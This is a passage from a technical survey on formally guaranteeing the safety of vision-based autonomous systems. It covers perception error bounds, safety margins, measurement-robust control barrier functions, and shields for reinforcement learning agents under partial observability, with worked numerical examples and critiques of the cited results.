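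Researchers have developed this idea into perception contracts. For each state $s$, a contract fixes the set $M(s)$ of estimates that perception may output, at least in a stated range of environments. The designer then proves that the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in $M(s)$ it receives. This largely answers the complaint that nobody can specify vision, because the contract describes distances and speeds instead of pixels.

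Showing that a network fulfils its contract remains an unsolved problem. Engineers can compare the network's estimates with measured distances, but only for images they have recorded. A proof for all images would again need a description of which images each state can produce. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) observes that perception contracts obtain their guarantees by assuming a bound on the vision system's accuracy.

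### The same objection to formal guarantees in general

Two critics of formal verification for AI make broader versions of these arguments that are not specific to reinforcement learning. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed and complete data on initial conditions as well as a model. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers obtained a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but the guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing.

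The point about initial conditions applies especially to shields, because a shield predicts the consequences of each action from the current state and so needs new initial conditions at every step. But Dickson asks for more than is necessary. As Ammann replies, the data don't have to be complete if the model allows for uncertainty.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that anyone who offers a proof relative to a world model still has to convince others that the model matches reality, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, but would keep formal verification as one method among several.

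Assuming that a component works correctly can still be progress if verifying that component is easier than solving the original problem, as it often is with brakes. For perception, verification means bounding a network's errors on images that nobody has collected yet, which may be the hardest part of the original problem.

Ammann's reply relies partly on monitors that switch to a backup controller when the data don't match the model. In the discussion below it, Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is true if the guarantee is unconditional, but designers with a conditional guarantee have good reason to monitor its conditions. The example with the constant 2-metre error shows, however, that a monitor can miss a violation.

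Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can build a sound over-approximation that is useful, and asks for a demonstration.

Fulton and colleagues agree that current verification techniques are insufficient for designing safe autonomous systems, but call pessimism about formal methods "premature". Hunt and colleagues describe absolute safety with untrusted perception as "epistemologically challenging". Their method starts with the most tractable case, in which the error in each object's position has a known bound.

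## Building a known perception error into the proof

Hunt, Fulton and their co-authors answered their own criticism by weakening the assumption of correct perception to allow errors up to a known size. They built this into Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning, a system they released in 2020 and published in revised form in 2021. The agent learns from images, a separate network locates the dangerous objects in the same images, and a proved rule checks each action against those positions.

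### From template matching to a trained detector

The predecessor of this system was FOSSIL, which Fulton and colleagues described in 2019. It located the car and the coyote in *Road Runner* by template matching, searching each frame for areas that resembled a stored picture of the object. The safety check used only these positions, while the agent learned from the whole frame.

Fulton and colleagues also used FOSSIL to test the common suggestion of penalizing the agent whenever the check rejects its action, so that it learns to avoid danger by itself. The penalty lowered the agent's overall performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states. In the grid experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, agents penalized in this way also learned worse routes. Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning has no such penalty.

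The newer system replaces template matching with a neural network, which Hunt and colleagues trained before the agent took its first action. They needed only one picture of each dangerous object and one background. A program then generated as many labelled images as training required by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions, with rotations and mirror images. For each type of object, the network estimates the probability that an object's centre is at each point on a coarse grid. A point counts as a detection if its probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring point has a higher one.

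### Four assumptions and a guard

Let $p_i$ be the true position of object $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ the position that the detector reports. The system relies on four assumptions:

- Every detected position is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, so $\lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for every object.
- The agent starts in a state that looks safe to the detector, and as long as it takes only permitted actions, it always has another one available.
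- The equations of motion allow every change that occurs between one set of detected positions and the next.
- The model of the control software allows everything the agent does.

In 2020, Hunt and colleagues called these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". In the 2021 version, they called the bound on detection errors "strong", explaining that no method exists for verifying that an object detector meets it and that no compelling evidence shows that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. They kept the assumption because no safety guarantee is possible without some limit on the vision system's errors.

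The guard first uses the detector to turn the current image into a list of positions. A controller monitor, derived from a proof in differential dynamic logic, then checks the agent's proposed action against these positions. If the action fails, the guard picks a permitted action uniformly at random. The guard is separate from the learning algorithm, so it works with any learning algorithm.

If the guard always replaced an unsafe action with the same safe one, proposing either action would have the same result, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over the other. Random substitution makes the result of an unsafe proposal less predictable, and Hunt and colleagues expect the agent to learn to avoid such proposals for that reason.

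### What the safety theorem concludes

The proof of the safety theorem uses the loop invariant $J$ from the proof of the model. Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the state estimate at step $t$. The first estimate satisfies the starting condition, which implies $J$. If $\hat{s}_t$ satisfies $J$ and the next estimate is one that the model can reach from it, then $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ also satisfies $J$, because the model preserves $J$. By induction every estimate satisfies $J$, and since $J$ implies safety,

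$$\textit{safe}(\hat{s}_t) \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

This is a statement about the estimate. The theorem does not mention the true state, and its proof never uses the bound $\varepsilon$.

The car that overran the stop sign in the earlier example had a constant error of 2 metres, which satisfies all four assumptions if $\varepsilon$ is 2 metres. The car stopped before the estimated position of the sign, as the theorem guarantees, but past the real one.

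### The margin that protects the true state

The missing step is a safety margin, which Hunt and colleagues include in a worked example about an obstacle on a straight line. Their rule permits an acceleration $a$ if

$$2B(o - x - \varepsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv),$$

where $x$ is the agent's position, $o$ the obstacle's, $v$ the speed, $B$ the strongest braking and $T$ the control interval. (The published formula has $x - o$, which would put the obstacle behind an agent that can only move forwards, so the sign is reversed here.) This is the stop-sign rule with $\varepsilon$ subtracted from the distance. The safety condition is also stricter, and requires the gap to stay larger than $\varepsilon$ instead of larger than zero.

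In this example, each detected position can be wrong by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the gap between two detected positions can be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. If the detected gap is larger than $\varepsilon$, the true gap is therefore larger than zero. The margin is twice the maximum position error, so a detector that can misplace both the agent and the obstacle by up to 2 metres requires a margin of 4 metres.

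For the stop sign, suppose that the only error is in the distance to the sign and that it is at most $\varepsilon$. With $d$, $\hat{d}$ and $D(v)$ again standing for the true, estimated and required distances, the check now permits acceleration only if $\hat{d} \ge D(v) + \varepsilon$. It follows that

$$d \ge \hat{d} - \varepsilon \ge D(v),$$

so every acceleration that passes the check on the estimate would also pass the original check on the true distance. The original proof then applies to the real car.

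At 10 metres per second $D(v)$ is 17.35 metres, so with an error of up to 2 metres the estimated distance to the sign must be at least 19.35 metres before the car may accelerate. In the earlier example, with the sign 16 metres away, the margin makes the car brake at once and stop 6 metres before the sign. The starting condition needs the same margin. A car at that speed needs 10 metres to stop, so its estimated distance at the start must be at least 12 metres.

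Arguing from the true distance has an advantage over the published theorem, because it needs only the real car to obey the equations of motion. The theorem requires successive estimates to fit those equations, which they do if the error is constant but usually do not if it fluctuates. If the error swings from 2 metres too far to 2 metres too near, the sign appears to jump 4 metres towards the car, which the model does not allow.

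Fluctuating errors can also leave the guard with no action it can permit. Suppose the sign is 18 metres away but appears to be 20 metres away, so the car accelerates for half a second. The car is now 12.75 metres from the sign, travelling at 11 metres per second, and needs 12.1 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. But if the sign now appears 2 metres too near, the estimated distance is 10.75 metres, and only 8.75 metres remain after subtracting the margin. The rule in Hunt and colleagues' example applies to braking as well as accelerating, so the guard rejects even full braking, although it would be safe. Their second assumption rules this situation out, but a designer still has to make sure that the assumption holds. For the stop sign, the designer can solve the problem by always permitting full braking, as the original model does.

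### Objects that are not on the list

However large the margin, the guard does not protect against objects that the detector misses. Hunt and colleagues' system applies the rule to each hazard on its list of detections. If the network gives a real obstacle a probability of 0.49, the obstacle does not go on the list and does not limit the agent's actions.

The bound on detection errors implicitly excludes missed objects, because it requires a detected position for every object. A designer who relies on the bound therefore needs evidence about both how far off the detector's positions are and whether it ever misses an object. Lowering the threshold of 0.5 would reduce missed objects, but it would also add obstacles that do not exist, which the agent would have to avoid too.

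### The best policy under the guard

Hunt and colleagues also prove that the guard does not distort what the agent learns. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, they treat the environment and the guard together as a new MDP. In this MDP an unsafe action has the same effect as a random safe one. With $A_\varphi(s)$ for the set of permitted actions in $s$, the new transition probabilities are

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1, \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|A_\varphi(s)|} \displaystyle\sum_{b \in A_\varphi(s)} P(s' \mid s,b) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

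and the rewards change in the same way.

A policy that proposes only permitted actions behaves the same in both environments. If a policy sometimes proposes forbidden actions, it behaves in the new environment like a safe policy that spreads the probability of those proposals evenly over the permitted actions. Each policy in the new environment therefore earns the same reward as some safe policy in the original one. So the best policy under the guard is also the best safe policy, and any improvement the agent makes under the guard is an equal improvement in the original environment.

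The 2020 version stated a stronger theorem, that any algorithm that finds the best policy in the original environment will find the best safe policy once the guard is added. That does not follow, because an algorithm may converge in one MDP and fail in another. The 2021 version drops this theorem and says only that existing convergence results carry over if they do not depend on special properties of the original environment.

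In these results, "safe" means only that an action passes the check on what the detector reports. Adding a margin to that check can rule out actions that are truly safe, so the best policy under the guard may earn less reward than the best truly safe policy.

### Results in four simple environments

Hunt and colleagues compared their system with the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, without the guard in four environments. In the first, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. In the second, a cruise control task, it follows another vehicle. In the third, it must reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

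In the fourth environment, an agent that only maximises reward can benefit from dangerous collisions. It earns reward for cleaning up messes, and if it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes take its place.

The table gives the medians of at least four training runs from the 2020 version:

| Environment | Unsafe actions without guard | Unsafe actions with guard | Final reward without guard | Final reward with guard |
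|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The only figures that differ in the 2021 version are those for the Xs and Os, where the ordinary learner took 14,108 unsafe actions and earned a reward of 10, and the guarded one earned 14.5. The guard barely reduced the agent's reward, and in cruise control it raised the reward a great deal. Neither agent learned the task well in the last two environments, so those rewards are weak evidence of how much the guard would reduce a competent agent's reward.

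In the game of Xs and Os, the detector located the Os but not the Xs, because the Xs are harmless. The agent still learned from the image to collect the Xs. This supports the claim that a designer needs to describe only the objects that matter for safety.

The results are weaker evidence about perception. The images were simple drawings in which objects never changed size, and the detector had trained on pictures of the same objects. In the three environments with continuous motion, separate sensors supplied the agent's speed and heading. The experiment shows that a proved rule can work with a very good learned detector, but not how often a detector on a real street would stay within its error bound.

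### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

Control engineers have developed a similar idea for systems that adjust their actions continuously. They describe safety with a function $h$ of the state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The system moves according to

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)u,$$

where $u$ is the control action, $f$ describes how the state would change without it, and $g$ describes what it adds. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if in every safe state some action satisfies

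$$L_f h(s) + L_g h(s)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, with one term for the system's own motion and one for the action. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$, so the system may approach danger quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer and stop approaching at the edge. A filter takes the action proposed by another controller, such as a learning agent, and replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality.

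The inequality needs the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced it with one that uses the estimate $\hat{s}$ and a bound $\varepsilon$ on the error, which may vary from image to image:

$$L_f h(\hat{s}) + L_g h(\hat{s})\,u - \varepsilon\,\big(K_f + K_\alpha + K_g \lVert u \rVert\big) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{s})).$$

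The constants $K_f$, $K_\alpha$ and $K_g$ limit how fast $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ can change with the state. If the true state is at most $\varepsilon$ away from the estimate, the value constrained by the old inequality can be lower at the true state than at the estimate by no more than the amount subtracted in the new one. An action that satisfies the new inequality at the estimate therefore satisfies the old one at the true state.

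The new condition again amounts to a margin. Suppose a cart's speed $u$ towards a wall can be set directly. Let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the wall and let $\alpha(h) = kh$. The ordinary condition is $u \le kd$, and the new one is $u \le k(\hat{d} - \varepsilon)$. With $k = 0.5$ per second, an estimated distance $\hat{d}$ of 18 metres and an error bound $\varepsilon$ of 2 metres, the cart may travel at up to 8 metres per second instead of 9.

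The term with $\lVert u \rVert$ is zero for the cart, because speed has the same effect on the distance wherever the cart is. The term matters for a robot driving towards a post. Steering left is correct if the robot is slightly to the left of the post's centre but wrong if it is slightly to the right, so a strong action based on a poor estimate can do more harm than a weak one.

For the same reason, there may be no action that satisfies the inequality. Dean and colleagues show that one exists as long as

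$$\varepsilon < \max\left\{ \frac{\lVert L_g h(\hat{s}) \rVert}{K_g},\; \frac{L_f h(\hat{s}) + \alpha(h(\hat{s}))}{K_f + K_\alpha} \right\}.$$

Either the action's effect must be large enough relative to the error, or the system's motion without the action must be safe enough. Engineers can use the formula to work out how accurate perception has to be in each state, and Dean and colleagues use a version of it to decide where to collect more training images.

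Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that must not tip too far. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt from a fixed camera. The Segway left the safe region with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the new one, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly more than the filter allowed for, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run. They also point out that machine learning researchers usually report average errors, whereas this guarantee needs a limit on the error in every state.

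### Larger errors and errors of unknown size

Work since 2025 has concentrated on errors that are large or of unknown size. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs a filter without using an error bound. The filter adds a term such as $\gamma_1 y + \gamma_2 y^2$, with $y = \lVert L_g h \rVert$, to require a larger safety margin where the action strongly affects $h$. If the errors are small, the system stays in the original safe region. If they are somewhat larger, it may leave that region, but only by a limited amount. An engineer still needs a bound on the error to determine which guarantee applies.

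The designer also has to choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. In a simulated corridor, high values kept a robot so close to the centre that it hardly followed its route. Very high values can weaken the guarantee, because they make the controller overreact to small changes in the estimate. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that their filter always exists when an ordinary barrier function does, but only for a system with no limit on how strongly it can act. Real brakes do have a limit, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers such systems. It shrinks the safe region so that an estimate inside the smaller region guarantees a true state inside the original one, and proves that a safe control action is always available there.

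*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several such filters on a simulated quadrotor, with 1,000 flights each. At one of the higher error levels, the ordinary filter failed on 17.7% of flights, and three versions of the filter by Nanayakkara and colleagues failed on between 3.8% and 15.7%. A filter that searches for one action that is safe in every possible state had no failures, but it took about 45 milliseconds per decision and sometimes did not get the quadrotor past the obstacle in time because it had trouble selecting a way around.

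Rober and colleagues propose a compromise in which the filter assumes the worst case for the system's own motion but treats the estimate as correct when calculating the effect of the action. It had no failures and took 2.3 milliseconds per decision. An additional calculation can sometimes confirm that a particular action is safe for every possible state. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. It is faster and less cautious and also had no failures, but it has no guarantee.

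The researchers tested the neural version on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten runs with the neural version, compared with seven out of ten with the ordinary filter. Ten runs are too few to estimate a collision rate, and the researchers had set the error bound to cover errors they had already measured or introduced.

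Another improvement is to let the robot choose its route based on how well it can see in each place. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a route and a controller together, using a perception error bound that varies by location, so the robot can detour through areas where its perception is more accurate. On a small race car with a laser sensor, the method was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. The guarantee holds if the true error never exceeds the bound, which the researchers calibrated from data.

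### Perception contracts

A single error bound requires the same accuracy in every state. Perception contracts, which Sayan Mitra and other researchers developed, give each state $s$ its own set $M(s)$ of acceptable estimates, so the required accuracy can vary by state.

Researchers have built contracts for lane keeping, for drones flying in formation and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for landing by camera.

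A moving vehicle cannot look up $M(s)$, because it does not know $s$. It can use the contract in reverse and ask which states could have produced the estimate $\hat{s}$ that it has just received:

$$M^{-1}(\hat{s}) = \{\, s : \hat{s} \in M(s) \,\}.$$

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such sets from data for a quadcopter that lands using a camera. The sets contain the true value with high probability. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used them, but not when the controller relied on the estimate alone.

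*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, from September 2026, uses the same idea to correct a car's perception while it drives. Given the current estimate, a neural network that outputs a range of answers instead of one proposes a set of possible true states. The method picks the most dangerous state in this set and passes it to the ordinary controller as if it were the true state. In the stop-sign example, that would be the nearest position where the sign could plausibly be. This in effect subtracts a margin from the estimated distance, and the margin grows when perception is uncertain, as in fog.

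In principle, this can also help with missed objects. If the network often fails to see cars in heavy fog, then the possible states when it reports "no car ahead" include some with a car ahead, and the vehicle would slow down to stay safe in the most dangerous of them. A fixed margin around detected positions cannot do this. However, the vehicle would also have to slow down on many empty roads.

The theorem behind the method states that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the set and any action that is safe in one state is also safe in less dangerous states. The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle, under 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car drove safely in all 54 with perfect perception, but with learned perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies and crashed or left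 its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journey by an average of 2.8%.

In the remaining 12 cases, the true state was outside the set at some point, so the theorem's condition did not hold. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. A single run involves hundreds of estimates, so the condition probably also failed in many of the successful runs without causing harm. The theorem doesn't explain those successes, because its guarantee requires the true state to be in the set every time. The researchers note that no method of learning the set from data can ensure this.

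## Shields that act on a set of possible states

A bound in metres suits errors that shift an object's position. In a finite model, an error means reporting one state when the system is in another, and the two states may require opposite actions. Several researchers have therefore built shields that check each action against every state the agent might be in. Some permit an action only if it is safe in all of those states, and others only if it is very probably safe.

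### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations $O$ and a probability $Z(o \mid s)$ that the agent receives observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. Specifying the probability of every camera image is infeasible, so Scarbro and Mangal treat the perception network's output as the observation. $Z$ is then a table of how often the network reports each state for each true state.

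The agent's software can keep track of a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state in view of all the actions and observations so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the action has taken the system. The factor $Z(o \mid s')$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

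In the grid with wind, the drone flies north from 2A and arrives in 2B with probability 0.9, but the wind pushes it into 3B with probability 0.1. Suppose the network identifies the correct cell 90% of the time and confuses 2B with 3B the other 10%. If it outputs 2B, the weights are $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for 2B and $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ for 3B, so the probability that the drone is in 3B is $0.01/0.82$, or about 1.2%. If it outputs 3B, both weights are 0.09 and the two cells are equally likely, because the drone's low chance of being in 3B offsets the network's accuracy.

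A shield for known states looks up only the reported cell. If the report is 2B but the drone is actually in 3B, the shield would let it fly east, which is unsafe from 3B.

### Tracking which states are possible

The most cautious solution is to block an action if it is unsafe in any state that has a nonzero probability. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, put such a shield around deep reinforcement learning agents. It ignores the probabilities in the belief and keeps only the belief's support, which is the set $B$ of states that are still possible. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

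$$B' = \{\, s' : Z(o \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

In the drone example, $B'$ contains both 2B and 3B, whichever one the network reports. The shield then permits only flying north, which is safe from either cell.

A set of possible states can leave the agent with no safe action even if each state is safe by itself. Suppose an aircraft is at one edge of a taxiway, but its software can't tell which one. It must turn right at the left edge and left at the right edge, so no action is safe in both cases. The shield has to prevent this situation from arising. The computer therefore solves the same game as for known states, but with sets of states instead of single states. A set is winning if a single strategy is certain to keep the agent out of unsafe states, whichever state in the set it starts from. The shield permits an action if every set the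 action could lead to is winning.

The game is played over sets of possible states, so its solution accounts for what the agent can still find out. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent with a limited range of vision must reach an exit while evading a faster robot. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent used a scan to narrow down where the robot could be.

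Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) developed the method behind this shield in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. The method uses the fact that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states with nonzero probability. To make an accident impossible, a strategy has to work from every state in that set, however likely each one is. The designer therefore needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible.

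If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as in any sound over-approximation. Carr and colleagues also give the agent a goal, so that the shield keeps it out of dead ends. The model must then contain exactly the transitions that can happen, because a false one might be the model's only route to the goal. With this model, an agent that keeps trying every permitted action reaches the goal with probability 1, though there is no limit on how long it takes.

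The drawback is that a model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 states, and deciding whether a set is winning takes exponential time in the worst case. Junges and colleagues avoid listing the sets by using a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for simple strategies, in which the action depends only on the latest observation. Each strategy it finds adds sets to the winning region, and later strategies can use these as shortcuts because reaching a winning set is as good as reaching the goal. The search may miss some winning sets. If it does, the shield blocks more actions than necessary but is still safe. The method worked on models with billions of possible sets.

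Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks. On average, the unshielded agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded agent in none. Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states as an extra input did not make it safe. When the researchers removed the shield partway through training, the agent broke the rule 1,867 times if they switched it off abruptly and 27 times if they phased it out gradually. None of the tasks involved a perception network, and the shield's model listed every observation that could occur.

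*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) makes it feasible to compute shields for larger models by splitting each model into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze. Each part has its own shield, which also covers the states just across its border, and an action is allowed only if every part's shield permits it. The paper proves that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if the parts together cover the whole model. Splitting cut the computing time for a maze with 101 states from 598 to 55 seconds. For a maze with 401 states, the split method took 27 minutes, while the undivided method exceeded the time limit.

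The theorem doesn't ensure that the parts' shields have an action in common. If the left and right halves of a taxiway were separate parts, their shields might permit only opposite turns, and an aircraft that could be in either half would have no permitted action.

A more basic problem is that real perception rarely rules out any state. If a network has even a tiny chance of reporting any state, whatever the true state is, then every report is compatible with every state, and the set of possible states never shrinks. A state with probability 0.0001 then restricts the agent as much as one with probability 0.49. In Scarbro and Mangal's 16-state model of a taxiing aircraft, no set was winning, and the shield blocked almost every run from the start.

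### Predicting a set of states from each image

Scarbro and colleagues leave out improbable states by having the perception network output a set that probably contains the true one. They use conformal prediction, which works with almost any network and takes four steps:

- An engineer collects $k$ calibration images that the network has not trained on and whose true states are known.
- For each image, a program calculates a score that is high if the network's output fits the true state badly. One common score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state.
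- The program sorts the scores and takes the one at position $\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of missing the truth.
- For a new image, the predicted set $C$ contains every state whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 825 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 785th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true state is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. The set therefore contains the true state with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

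The shield then permits the actions that are safe in every state of the set:

$$\hat{\Delta}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \Delta(s),$$

where $\Delta(s)$ contains the actions that an ordinary shield with risk limit $\lambda$ permits when the state is known to be $s$. If the network can't decide between 2B and 3B, for example, the drone may fly north but not east.

Scarbro and colleagues built such a shield for a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft on a taxiway. Five positions and three headings give 15 states, which can form 32,767 possible sets. The shield can work out the permitted actions when a set comes up, so it doesn't need a table of all the sets. The designer also doesn't need a model of how camera images depend on the aircraft's position.

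If the predicted set contains the true state, every action the shield permits is also one that the ordinary shield would permit there. This suggests a local guarantee for each step,

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda\right] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the risk of action $a$ in the true state. But the probability $1-\alpha$ holds for images like those used for calibration, and the shield itself changes which places the agent visits and so which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues state the formula as a goal and leave the proof under the agent's own data distribution to future work. They suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on, recalibrating, and repeating this several times, but they have not shown that it would produce the guarantee.

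They also leave to future work any global guarantee, meaning a limit on the probability of an accident over a whole run. Their bound of $1-(1-\lambda)^n$ applies only when perception is perfect. Even the local guarantee would be optimistic, because $\sigma$ measures risk assuming that the agent sees perfectly from the next step on and always takes the safest action.

The conformal shield also has no memory and uses only the latest set of possible states. Suppose an aircraft was clearly at the left edge of the taxiway a moment ago, but the latest image produces a set containing both edges. The aircraft can't have crossed the taxiway in one step, so a belief would rule out the right edge. The conformal shield doesn't rule it out and finds no action that is safe at both edges, so the aircraft is stuck.

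### Intervals for the network's error rates

The shield that Scarbro and Mangal published in April 2026 uses both memory and probabilities. It starts from a shield for known states, $\Omega$, and calculates the probability that $\Omega$ would permit an action in the true state:

$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s \,:\, a \in \Omega(s)} b(s).$$

The action passes if this probability is at least a threshold $\beta$. After the network reports 2B in the drone example, flying east is safe with probability 98.8%, so it passes with $\beta = 0.95$ but not with $\beta = 0.99$.

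This calculation needs the network's error rates, which engineers can only estimate. If the network misread 5 of 100 test images of a certain state, the true rate might well be 3% or 8%. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of images, to calculate a confidence interval for each entry of the table $Z$. For 5 errors in 100, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. For an error that never occurred in 100 images, it runs from 0 to 3.6%, so the shield still allows for errors that didn't appear in the test.

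All 256 intervals, one for each combination of 16 states and 16 possible reports, have to be right at the same time. For this to happen with a probability of 95%, each may fail with a probability of only $0.05/256$. The upper limit for an error never seen in 100 images then rises from 3.6% to 8.8%. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that adding up the failure probabilities is conservative, since the intervals for one state come from the same images.

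A range of error rates leads to a range of beliefs. Calculating this range exactly is impractical because the number of extreme cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. The shield therefore keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. Together, these limits form an envelope wide enough to contain every possible belief. The shield updates them by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

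The belief update isn't linear, so Scarbro and Mangal have to rewrite it. One difficulty is that it multiplies two uncertain numbers, the predicted probability $y$ of a state and the probability $w$ that this state produces the report. If $y$ is at least $L$ and $w$ is at least $w^-$, then $(y-L)(w-w^-)$ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

$$yw \ge w^- y + L w - L w^-.$$

The right side is linear because $L$ and $w^-$ are fixed numbers. Three similar inequalities bound the product from the other sides, and the four together replace it. A change of variables removes the other difficulty, the division by the total, without affecting the result.

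The inequalities allow some combinations that can't occur, and so does describing the beliefs with separate limits for each state. These extra combinations can make the shield block an action that should pass, but they can't make it permit one that fails the test for some possible belief.

### A two-state example

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with a system that has two states and stays in whichever one it is in. At present the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network can report $o$ or $\bar{o}$, with these probabilities:

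| True state | Reports $o$ | Reports $\bar{o}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two reports' probabilities must add up to 1, which narrows their ranges. In state 1, the probability of $\bar{o}$ is between 0.10 and 0.30, so the probability $w_1$ of $o$ is between 0.7 and 0.9. In state 2, the probability $w_2$ of $o$ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

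The network now reports $o$. If $b_1$ is the old probability of state 1, the two states get the weights $b_1 w_1$ and $(1-b_1)\, w_2$, and the new probability of state 1 is its share of the total weight. This share increases with $b_1$ and $w_1$ and decreases with $w_2$. The lowest value therefore combines the smallest $b_1$ and $w_1$ with the largest $w_2$, and the highest value does the opposite:

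$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538, \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.871.$$

The probability range for state 1 has moved from $[0.4, 0.6]$ to $[0.538, 0.871]$. State 1 is now more likely, but its probability is less certain. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower limit, so it permits the action with a threshold of 0.5 but not with 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every input range would calculate a probability of 0.727 and permit the action in both cases.

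More reports can determine whether the action passes. If the network reports $o$ again, the same calculation gives a range of 0.671 to 0.968, so the action passes with a threshold of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.95, it passes after six reports of $o$ in a row.

This way of accumulating evidence assumes that each observation depends only on the current state, as in a POMDP, so six reports count as six separate pieces of evidence. Real perception may violate this assumption, because a shadow that misleads a network in one video frame will probably mislead it in the next. Six identical reports may then provide little more evidence than one, and the intervals don't reflect this if engineers estimated them from unrelated images.

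### How the guarantee shrinks with time

Scarbro and Mangal prove a limit on accidents over a whole run, which the conformal shield lacks. Let $C$ now be a set of safe states, and suppose that any action $\Omega$ permits in one of them keeps the system in $C$ with a probability of at least $\gamma$. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) If the system starts in $C$ and takes only actions that the new shield permits, then

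$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{data}}\Big[\, \mathbb{P}(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H \,\Big] \ge c.$$

The inner probability is over what happens during a run, and the outer one is over the labelled data from which the engineers calculated the intervals. The probability that all the intervals contain the true rates is $c$. With $c = 0.95$, up to one data set in twenty could produce an interval that doesn't contain the true rate, and the bound might then be wrong for every run.

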